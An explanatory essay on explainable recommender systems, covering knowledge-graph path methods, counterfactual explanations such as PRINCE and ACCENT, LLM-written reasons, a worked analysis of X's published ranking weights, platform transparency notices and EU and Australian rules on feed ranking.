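A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a product and its brand. If the graph also includes users and their purchases, a recommender can search it for a path from a user to a new product and present that path as the reason. *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes PGPR, a well-known system of this kind built using Amazon data. In one example, a user had bought a shampoo that reviewers described with the words "nourish" and "lightening". A review of a conditioner contained the same words, so PGPR recommended the conditioner. The path ran from the user to the shampoo, then to the shared words, then to the conditioner.

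PGPR works in four steps:

1. It learns an embedding for everything in the graph, including the relation "purchase". The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is $f(u,i) = (\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r}_{\text{purchase}}) \cdot \mathbf{i} + b_i$, where $b_i$ is a constant for the item.
2. It trains a small network, the agent, to walk through the graph from the user, choosing among at most 250 links at each step. If the walk ends at an item after three steps, the agent's reward is the item's score divided by the user's highest score for any item. Otherwise the reward is zero.
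3. The trained agent follows the 25 most probable links from the user, five links from each place it reaches, and one from each of those. On beauty products, about 60 of these 125 paths ended at an item, and they led to about 37 different items out of 12,101.
4. If several paths lead to the same item, PGPR keeps the most probable one as the explanation. It then ranks the items by reward.

Xian and colleagues claim that the paths "directly reflect how the decisions are generated", which is true of the choice of candidates but not of their order. PGPR can't recommend an item that no path reaches, but it orders the items by a reward that depends only on the user, the item and the purchase relation. The conditioner would get the same reward if the agent had reached it through its brand. PGPR calculates this reward by comparing embeddings, which the user never sees. Xian and colleagues also report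 that a related method, which matched embeddings directly and looked for paths afterwards, was slightly more accurate than PGPR.

Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, criticise earlier graph methods, including PGPR, for neglecting faithfulness. Their system, LOGER, learns weights for rules such as "recommend an item of the same brand as one the user bought". It combines these weights with an embedding score to rank items, and also uses them to guide its search for paths. The rules therefore help determine the ranking, unlike PGPR's paths.

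The same study's test of faithfulness is less convincing. It compares the proportions of each kind of path in a user's explanations with the proportions in the paths that connect the user to past purchases, and a score of 0 means they are identical. For mobile phone products, LOGER scored 0.47 and PGPR 0.56. But a system could do well on this test even if it ignored paths when ranking and afterwards picked ones that resemble the user's history.

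A path can also contain false facts. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, examined an earlier system that generated paths with a language model, one link at a time. Only 6% of its three-link paths on film data, and 10% on music data, consisted entirely of links that existed in the graph. In a survey of 164 people, only 23.3% detected the errors. Balloccu and colleagues' own system, PEARLM, prevents such errors by allowing the model to choose only links that are in the graph. They call the share of paths without false links the "path faithfulness rate", but a path that agrees with the graph may still have had no effect on the ranking.

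Explanations can also compromise other people's privacy. A shop might recommend a product because someone the user follows bought something in the same category. Removing the name may not hide who it was if the user follows only a few people, and leaving the person out altogether makes the explanation unfaithful to the system's actual reason.

### The smallest set of past actions

Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019) raise this privacy objection in *PRINCE* and propose explanations that mention only the user's own actions. PRINCE looks for the smallest set of actions whose removal would put a different item first. The result is a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In one example, PRINCE explained a recommendation for a baby stroller by a single action, the user's high rating of a storage unit for baby things. Without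 that rating, the top recommendation would have been a Google Chromecast.

To illustrate the search, suppose a user has clicked on five posts, and a feed ranks a post about marathon training above a pasta recipe. In this simplified ranker, each click adds a fixed amount to each candidate's score.

| Past click | Adds to marathon post | Adds to pasta recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of running shoes | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
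| Photos of a city race | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Meals for runners | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Stretching video | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Guide to baking bread | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Total | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The two posts swap places only if the differences for the removed clicks add up to more than 0.32, and no single click is enough. Removing the shoe review reduces the gap to 0.07, and also removing the race photos brings it to −0.11, so the recipe moves ahead. The explanation is therefore: "If you had not clicked on the shoe review and the race photos, you would have seen the pasta recipe first."

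The click on meals for runners contributed most to the marathon post's score, but it isn't in the explanation because it raised the recipe's score almost as much. Someone who removed clicks in order of their contribution to the marathon post would start with that one and have to remove three clicks instead of two.

Trying every combination would mean checking 31 sets of clicks here, and about $10^{30}$ for a user with 100 actions. Sorting by difference avoids this, provided that the differences stay the same whichever actions are removed. Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that this holds for their recommender, which is based on Personalized PageRank. It simulates a random walk through a graph of users, items, reviews and categories that keeps jumping back to the user, and it scores each item by how often the walk visits it. Removing an action changes all the scores, but the sign of the gap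 between two items depends on a sum with one fixed term per remaining action:

$$\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{remaining actions}} W_a \bigl(P_a(\text{rec}) - P_a(\text{alt})\bigr)$$

Here $W_a$ is the original probability that the walk leaves the user through action $a$. $P_a(\text{rec})$ and $P_a(\text{alt})$ are the scores of the recommended item and the alternative when the walk starts from the item or review that $a$ links to the user, in a graph with all the user's actions removed. PRINCE deletes the actions with the largest terms until the sum falls below zero. It repeats this for each alternative on a short list and returns the smallest set of deleted actions it finds.

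Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on 500 Amazon users and 500 users of the book site Goodreads, each with between 10 and 100 actions. When the replacement item had to come from the top five recommendations, the average explanation contained 3.41 actions on Amazon and 1.66 on Goodreads. Choosing which actions to remove only by their contribution to the recommended item required 4.62 and 2.19. When the replacement could come from the top 20, PRINCE's averages fell to 1.80 and 1.11, so the length of an explanation depends partly on how many alternatives the company considers.

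How useful it is to list the clicks behind a recommendation probably also depends on how strong the user's interest is. If someone has clicked on two hundred posts about running, dozens of those clicks might have to be removed before the system stopped recommending a post about a marathon, and a list that long would explain very little. "You often click on posts about running" would be a better explanation, although no single click was necessary for the recommendation.

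### Estimating a removal without retraining

PRINCE's guarantee applies only to the type of recommender it was designed for. In a neural recommender, the way to remove an action depends on how the model uses the user's history. If the model takes the user's recent history as input, an engineer can delete a click from the input and run the model again. But many recommenders store each user's tastes in an embedding learned during training. To test the effect of removing a click from such a model, the engineer has to delete it from the training data and retrain the model, which is far too slow to repeat for every possible set of actions.

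Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, or error, over $n$ examples. Each example pulls the parameters towards values that suit it, and at the minimum these pulls balance. If an engineer removes example $z$, its pull disappears and the parameters shift by approximately

$$\hat\theta^{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

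The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the model's parameters. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the same pull shifts the parameters.

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that predicts the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the loss for each number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the parameter by −6/5, to 2.8. The true average of the other four is 2.5, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but a fifth too small. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows. Recommenders have many examples in total, but a user's embedding depends largely on that user's own actions, which may number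 only a few dozen.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) uses influence functions to extend PRINCE's approach to neural models. Its method, ACCENT, estimates how removing each of the user's actions would change the scores of the recommended item and a possible replacement. The difference between the two changes is the action's influence on the gap between the items' scores. ACCENT then adds up these influences, largest first, until their total exceeds the gap. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses ACCENT, gives an example: a user got *John Wick* because they had liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise have got *Mean Girls*.

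Researchers can test whether such a sentence is true. Tran and colleagues used their method, ACCENT, to generate an explanation for each of 452 MovieLens users. They then deleted the films it named from the training data, retrained the model and checked whether the predicted film replaced the original recommendation. When the replacement came from the top five recommendations, the prediction was correct for 57% of users with one neural recommender, NCF, and 82% with another, RCF. Choosing which films to delete by RCF's attention weights did worse, at 73% to 77%. ACCENT was the best of the methods they compared, but more than four in ten of its explanations for NCF were wrong.

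Tran and colleagues identify two causes. First, to save computation, ACCENT assumes that removing an action changes only the embeddings of the user and the item involved, whereas retraining can change every parameter. For NCF, the typical error of the estimated influence was 0.36, slightly larger than the error from predicting the average influence every time (0.34, the standard deviation of the true values). Second, ACCENT treats the influence of a set of actions as the sum of their individual influences. This sometimes overestimates the total, so the search stops before it has removed enough actions.

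Searching for short explanations adds to the risk. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) found that a greedy search that updates its choices step by step can produce smaller sets but may make more errors. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining once at the end and continuing the search if the recommendation hasn't changed. This would catch the errors, but it requires a full training run for each explanation, which influence functions were meant to avoid.

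### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain a recommendation in a fluent sentence, such as "You will like this sweater for its cute design." To train such a model, developers need examples of good reasons. Nobody has a large collection of the true reasons for a recommender's decisions, so developers often use customers' reviews. The model receives a user and a product and learns to write something close to that user's review of the product.

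A review is a poor substitute for an explanation of a ranking, because the customer wrote it after buying the product and knew nothing about the ranker. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) includes an example in which a sweater review becomes a model explanation that the user would appreciate the cute design but may dislike the cheap-feeling material. The material can hardly be why a shop recommended the sweater. Some systems do connect the text to the recommender. XRec, for instance, feeds a recommender's embeddings into a large language model, but this doesn't ensure that the resulting text describes how the recommender used them.

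Kabongo and Guigue tested six systems on five categories of Amazon products. They used a language model to split customers' reviews into single statements about the product, then checked the systems' explanations against these. The share of generated statements that the review supported ranged from 4.4% to 32.9%, depending on the system and category. The explanations covered at most 29.9% of the statements in the reviews. Yet they scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, a common measure that compares texts by the embeddings of their words, evidently because they sounded like the reviews.

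The low figures don't mean that most of the statements were false, because a system might correctly write that a sweater is warm when the customer mentioned only its size. The checking also depended on language models, which make mistakes. But on a second automatic measure, XRec's statements in four of the five categories were on average more likely to contradict even the best-matching statement in the review than to follow from it.

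*Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) proposes choosing statements from existing reviews instead of writing new ones. This prevents the system from inventing claims, though a reviewer's claim can still be wrong. In tests on four categories of Amazon products, choosing the most popular statements about an item worked better on average than the best personalised models. An explanation presented as specific to a particular customer may therefore be worse than one that repeats what most reviewers mention.

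Both studies measure agreement with reviews, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a sentence reflected how the ranker chose the item. A better test would randomise the ranker's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image networks, and check whether the stated reason changes. When the sentence names a past purchase, an engineer can also delete that purchase and see whether the recommendation changes. A safer design would first use a method like PRINCE to find the user's actions that decided the recommendation, then use the language model or a fixed template only to put them into words.

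### From public datasets to live feeds

Researchers have mostly developed these methods on small, tidy datasets of films, books and shopping. The MovieLens data that Tran and colleagues used started with 943 users and 1,682 films, and each action was a rating. PRINCE's Amazon sample had about 2,000 users. A live feed may use thousands of signals, including how long someone paused on a video, and new posts arrive all the time.

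In a large system, each explanation can take a lot of computation. PRINCE took about a minute per explanation on Amazon data when it had to compute the scores it needed, but about a millisecond or less when they were already available. A feed would have to keep updating those scores as people posted and clicked. Influence functions require calculations with the model's Hessian, and these get harder as the number of parameters grows.

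A feed's separate stages cause a different problem. In the example with five clicks, both posts were already candidates. On a real platform, deleting the click on the shoe review might stop the retrieval stage from finding the marathon post at all, or a rule that spaces out posts by the same author might decide which post comes first. An explanation of the ranker alone would miss both effects. A counterfactual that is faithful to the whole feed requires running every stage again without the click.

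The signals are also hard to put into words. A list of forty short pauses would mean little to a user, so a platform has to summarise them, as Instagram does with its lists of topics. The summary may be accurate about the user's interests but wrong about why a particular post appeared. Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that only the company running a recommender can produce true explanations of it, because outsiders can merely find connections that look convincing.

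## X's published ranking code, worked through

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes code for its feed, so outsiders can check part of its ranking directly instead of inferring it from users' histories and the posts they see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that at the first release, in March 2023, the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Outsiders could now calculate the last part of the ranking exactly if they had the model's predictions for a post, but X doesn't publish those.

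### Four releases

The code Twitter published in 2023 collected about 1,500 candidate posts, narrowed them down with a simple ranker and scored those that remained with a neural network. Brigadir and Boykis (2023) note in *Awesome Twitter Algo* that the release left out the data, the models' parameters, most configuration files and much of the code for detecting posts that break the rules. Each scoring weight in the main code was set to 0.0 as a placeholder. The real values were in a separate repository, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*.

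On 20 January 2026, X published a new system. Its ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. Phoenix makes its predictions from the user's past likes, replies and shares, without the hand-built input features of the older system. X withheld the trained model and its training data. This time it also withheld the weights, "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

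A May release added a program that runs retrieval and ranking in sequence, along with a small trained version of Phoenix that has two transformer layers. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) points out that this release showed how X had built the system but not the settings. On 13 August, X published the weights, rules for hiding posts, and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that earlier releases had mostly contained a demonstration version of the model.

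### From predictions to an order

For each viewer and post, X multiplies Phoenix's predictions by the weights and adds up the results. Antipov and *X published the real rules of reach* give the same figures for the main weights in August:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
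| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Few people copy links, so the prediction for that action needs a large weight to affect the score. The weight of 20 doesn't mean that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

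Suppose two posts compete for the same viewer, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Adds to A | Probability for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.06 | 0.0300 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.003 | 0.0150 | 0.001 | 0.0050 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 |
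| Score | | | 0.0403 | | 0.0347 |

Post A ranks higher, although the viewer is more likely to like B. Likes put B ahead by 0.010, but A leads by 0.010 on replies and 0.008 on copied links, and loses only about 0.002 for its higher risk of being reported. These terms faithfully explain why A ranked above B, so LIME and Shapley values aren't needed.

Now suppose the viewer follows B's author but not A's. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which cuts A to 0.0302 and puts B first. The formula also gives an exact counterfactual: A would have stayed ahead if its reply probability had been 0.0042 instead of 0.003. X applies the same factor to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. If A were an original post, and its author and the viewer followed each other, A's reply weight would be 20 instead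 of 5 and its score would rise to 0.0853.

A 25% cut in a post's score may shrink its audience by more or less than 25%, depending on how other posts score. Here the cut moves A out of first place, but A would have stayed first if B had scored 0.02. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point about the 2023 code in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. That code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and he warned that their reach could have grown by less or more than that.

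A mask inside Phoenix's transformer blocks connections between candidate posts, so a post's predictions depend only on the post and the viewer. X explains in *X For You Feed Algorithm* that this keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. For three minutes after a request, a refresh can draw on up to 750 stored candidates and skip Phoenix. The mask also makes predictions easier to explain, because an engineer who wants to know why A's reply probability was 0.003 can ignore the thousands of other candidates. The code contains a mode that scores posts relative to their batch's average, which would make A's score depend on the other posts, but X has switched it off.

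### Adjustments after the sum

A post's final place does depend on its rivals, because X applies several rules to the scores. One of them stops a single author from filling the feed. If $k$ posts by the same author already rank higher, the reported figures fit the multiplier

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{k}$$

so the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. If B were its author's second post, its score would fall to 0.0217 and A would be first again, even with the 0.75 factor.

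Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A later step penalises posts that are too similar to each other. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so it has spares if the visibility checks remove any. It may then move posts again to keep advertisements away from sensitive content.

These rules are heuristics, although X claims to have eliminated "most heuristics" from the system, and they can override the order that Phoenix's predictions would give. They are easier to explain than Phoenix because people can read them, but to explain one viewer's feed, an investigator would also need a record of which rules applied to which posts.

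### Predicted actions and real ones

The weights in X's ranking code multiply probabilities, so a thousand likes do not add 500 to a post's score. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. Social Media Today made a similar mistake when it described the weights as points "per action".

On 14 August, X added an explanation to the code that says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would be 234/(0.5 × 1,000), or 47%, of the like term. On average, then, the risk of a report subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

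Real reports can still matter, because Phoenix learns from what users have done. According to X's comments in the code, as Antipov describes them, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts only if the person reporting saw the post in their home feed. This should weaken campaigns that share a link to a post and ask people to report it.

The same confusion between predictions and counts appears in descriptions of the 2023 system. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that it calculated scores from the real numbers of likes, shares and replies. In analyses of the code from the time, however, Narayanan described the score as a weighted sum of probabilities from learned models, and Brigadir and Boykis also wrote that Twitter scored tweets by predicted probabilities. The 2026 system still uses predictions, but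 a different model makes them.

Sources also disagree about the 2023 weights. Engadget reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets, while *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a retweet. Twitter probably published both figures. The higher one also appears in Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from the week after the release, and Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once. X's later cut from 13.5 to 5 doesn't necessarily mean that it values replies less, because the new weight multiplies the predictions of a different model.

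### What the critics wanted

The January release drew strong criticism. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X was giving a "pretense" of transparency, because nobody could audit the system with such a "redacted" version. Lazzaroni complained that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the rest of the code.

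In August X met part of these demands by publishing the weights and the training code. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the release. But X still withholds the parameters of the live model. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X also left out the advertising auction, the code that builds a user's history of actions, and the real values of several cutoffs, which it replaced with 9.99.

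A researcher can train Phoenix on the synthetic data that X supplies and get probabilities from it, but not the probabilities that ordered anyone's feed. Narayanan argued in 2023 that data matter much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data. Lazzaroni's and Foroughifar's objections therefore still largely apply, though X has a good reason to keep the model and data closed. Narayanan thought that publishing Twitter's model and data would have violated users' privacy.

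Even a complete release would leave Phoenix opaque, and Thickstun worries that X's own engineers no longer understand how it makes decisions. They could test the effect of a past reply by deleting it from a viewer's history and running the system again. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that X's retrieval model also uses an embedding it has learned for each user, so some of the reply's effect might remain.

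The missing model also limits what the code can show about political bias. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a preference into the code. He thinks the model has learned to favour right-wing populists because their posts provoke strong reactions. The published formula has no political term, but it would still produce a slanted feed if the predicted probabilities were slanted. Testing Wiedemann's claim requires experiments on the live feed.

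### Whether the code is authentic and current

Several readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside X can verify that it runs the code it publishes. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says the published code is the ranking code the platform uses every day. Messing saw nothing in 2023 to suggest that the published parts weren't authentic, but outsiders can't tell from reading the code whether X's servers run a different version.

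The published weights also go out of date, so explaining an old feed requires the weights from the day it was ranked. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, found that the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by early December. He also reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. If the other weights in the example stayed the same, the new like weight would reduce A's original lead from 0.0057 to 0.0015, and any like weight above 0.783 would put B first.

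Some changes don't show in the weights. In October Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence these models have, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that X says in its description of the label that the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. But the last switch for this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

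### Visibility labels and Under the Hood

A separate set of rules determines whether X may show a post, and these rules are stricter for viewers who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to these viewers. One uses a spam detector designed to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. An author whose post triggers it may get the usual reactions from followers but few or none from new readers, which could explain some complaints of "shadowbanning", or hidden restrictions on a post's reach.

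With the August release, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets authors download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. X keeps the Grok-based systems that predict rule violations secret so that spammers can't use the code to evade them. An author may therefore learn that a post has a label but not what in the post caused it.

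Coleman wants the public to be able to answer "Why am I seeing this post?" for themselves. To do that, a viewer would need Phoenix's predictions for the post, the scores of competing posts and the adjustments X applied to each, none of which Under the Hood provides.

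## What platforms tell users about ranking, and what the law requires

Facebook has had a menu item called "Why am I seeing this?" since 2014 for advertisements and since 2019 for ordinary posts. For a post, it opens a short notice that gives the user's connection to the post, such as membership in the group where it appeared. The notice also lists a few signals that tend to affect ranking, such as how often the user comments on that author's posts.

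A notice like this can be true but misleading. In the worked example from X's code, post A ranked above post B because of replies and copied links, although the viewer was more likely to like B. A notice beside A could truthfully say that the viewer often likes such posts, even though likes counted in B's favor.

### Notices and controls

Google's equivalent is a panel called "About this result". In 2021 Google added a list of reasons why the page matched the query: the query words that appear on the page, related words, links from other pages that use those words, and the page's language and region. Most other results match for the same reasons, so the list can't explain why one page ranks third and another eighth.

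In June 2023 Meta published 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram. Each describes how one part of a service, such as the main feed, gathers posts, which signals it uses, what it predicts and how it orders the results. The cards are global explanations that name many signals but omit their weights, so a reader can't work out which signals decided the order of two posts.

Meta's newer tools let users adjust their recommendations. Instagram introduced Your Algorithm in December 2025, starting with Reels, its short videos. It lists topics that Instagram has inferred users like, and they can remove topics or add their own. Facebook introduced similar controls in October 2026, and Meta says users can add and manage topics from the menu on any post. If they click "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. Large language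 models interpret the answers, and recommendations are supposed to change within the same session.

None of these new tools shows why a user sees a particular post. Suppose the list of topics includes "running" and a post about a marathon appears. The ranker may have picked it because the user is interested in running, because a friend commented on it, or because it was popular that day. Meta mentions "thousands of other signals" besides likes, comments and viewing, and a list of topics can't show which of them affected the ranking.

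Users can experiment by editing the list, but the result reveals little about what caused the original ranking. If a user deletes "running" and the marathon posts stop, the ranker may still have selected the earlier posts for some other reason, because the deletion is a new instruction that it didn't have before. This may not matter to users who want fewer posts about running, but it does matter to an author or a regulator who wants to know why the ranker selected those posts.

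### Tests of notices and buttons

To test a notice, researchers need to know the true reason for at least some decisions. In advertising, they can do this by buying advertisements themselves. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, collected advertisements and Facebook's explanations for them through a browser extension that 35 people installed. They then ran advertising campaigns aimed at these people and compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen.

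The explanations were often incomplete. Besides basic details such as age and location, Facebook named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had used, and it tended to choose the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both "music" and "debt relief", the notice would probably mention only music. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a harmless, popular one. Some explanations also suggested criteria that the advertiser had never specified. Facebook's separate page of inferred interests also left out information that Facebook had obtained from data brokers.

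The study describes Facebook in 2018 and covers only the advertiser's choices. Facebook's models also select which members of the target group see an advertisement, and the researchers couldn't compare the notices with that part of the decision.

For ordinary posts, nobody outside the company knows the true reason a post was shown, but researchers can still catch some false ones. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked TikTok's "Why this video" notices using automated accounts whose actions they had fully recorded. TikTok's reasons were mostly generic, and some cited actions that the accounts had never taken. A reason that passes this check may still not be the true one, because the account could have taken the action without it affecting the ranking.

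Feedback buttons are easier to test than the reasons platforms give for recommendations, because researchers can measure whether a button changes later recommendations. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, none. The researchers collected over 500 million recommendations and used a trained model to estimate how many resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. The table gives the share of such recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented, compared with the control group.

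| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. The objection is fair, since the measure counted similar videos from other channels as failures. But by that measure, clicking "Not interested" prevented only about one unwanted video in nine, and users probably expect it to prevent more.

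A later experiment got a much better result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then each try a single method of getting rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" on the home page worked best, removing 88% of the recommendations on that topic on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In the accompanying survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed.

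The two results for "Not interested" differ partly because the automated accounts had short histories about a single topic and clicked the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing and clicked it when they wanted to. YouTube may also have changed its system between the studies. The 88% is best read as what a persistent user with a simple history can achieve, and Mozilla's 11% is probably closer to ordinary use.

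Meta's claim that Facebook's recommendations respond within a session needs the same kind of test, but only Meta can easily withhold some users' edits from the ranker at random.

### What EU law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules on ranking. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and adds duties for very large platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects companies that depend on a platform or search engine to reach customers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions that use their data.

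| Provision | What it requires | General description or reason for one decision? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | The main parameters of a recommender, and the reasons for their relative importance, in the terms and conditions | General description |
| DSA, Article 38 | For very large services, at least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Neither |
| DSA, Article 26 | The main parameters that determined who sees an advertisement, accessible from the advertisement itself | Reason for one decision |
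| DSA, Article 17 | A statement of reasons to the author when a platform removes or demotes a post as illegal or against its rules | Reason for one decision |
| DSA, Article 40 | For very large services, data for regulators and researchers, and an account of how the algorithms work for regulators who ask | General description, for regulators |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | The main parameters of a ranking, their relative importance, and any effect of payment | General description |
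| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions | Reason for one decision |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions why they suggest certain information to users. These terms are the same for everybody. A platform can comply by stating that it considers a user's likes, follows and viewing time, and that recent activity counts for more. It doesn't have to explain why it showed someone a particular post.

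Article 17 sets a more specific duty to give an author reasons, under which the platform has to state the facts behind its decision, the rule that the post broke and whether it used automated tools. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam applied the article to X, which had restricted the visibility of Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account without giving him a proper reason. But the article covers only demotions for illegal content or broken rules. An author whose post spreads poorly because the ranker predicts few replies has no right to a statement, although the effect on the post's audience may be the same.

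The most demanding standard comes from a case about credit. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which is in effect a faithful explanation. The court said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that it might help to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

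This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the position of one post in one feed will rarely qualify. A creator or shop that loses most of its income after a demotion would have a better argument.

Companies that depend on search are entitled to less explanation than the credit applicant was. Under Article 5 of the platform-to-business regulation, a search engine must publish its main ranking parameters and keep the description up to date. If it delists a website or changes the site's position after a third party complains, it must let the site's owner inspect the complaint. Without such a complaint, a hotel that drops from second to twentieth place has no right to know why. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of this regulation, partly because newer laws overlap with it.

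### Australia's opt-out

Australia has focused on user choice. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the lower house, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in 12 months. The maximum fine is the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of worldwide turnover.

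Platforms in Australia will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows the friends and creators the user follows. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option leaves open how a platform orders the posts from followed accounts. The platform could still sort them by predicted likes and replies. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes the measure more broadly than the government does, as an option to "turn off algorithms".

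Under the EU rule, a feed without profiling can't use the viewer's history to predict what they will like, but it can still include strangers' posts, such as the most popular videos in the country. An Australian who opts out would stop seeing recommended posts from strangers, but might still get a personalised order. Only a chronological feed of followed accounts is easy to explain completely. A post appears because the user follows its author, and the first post is first because it is the newest.

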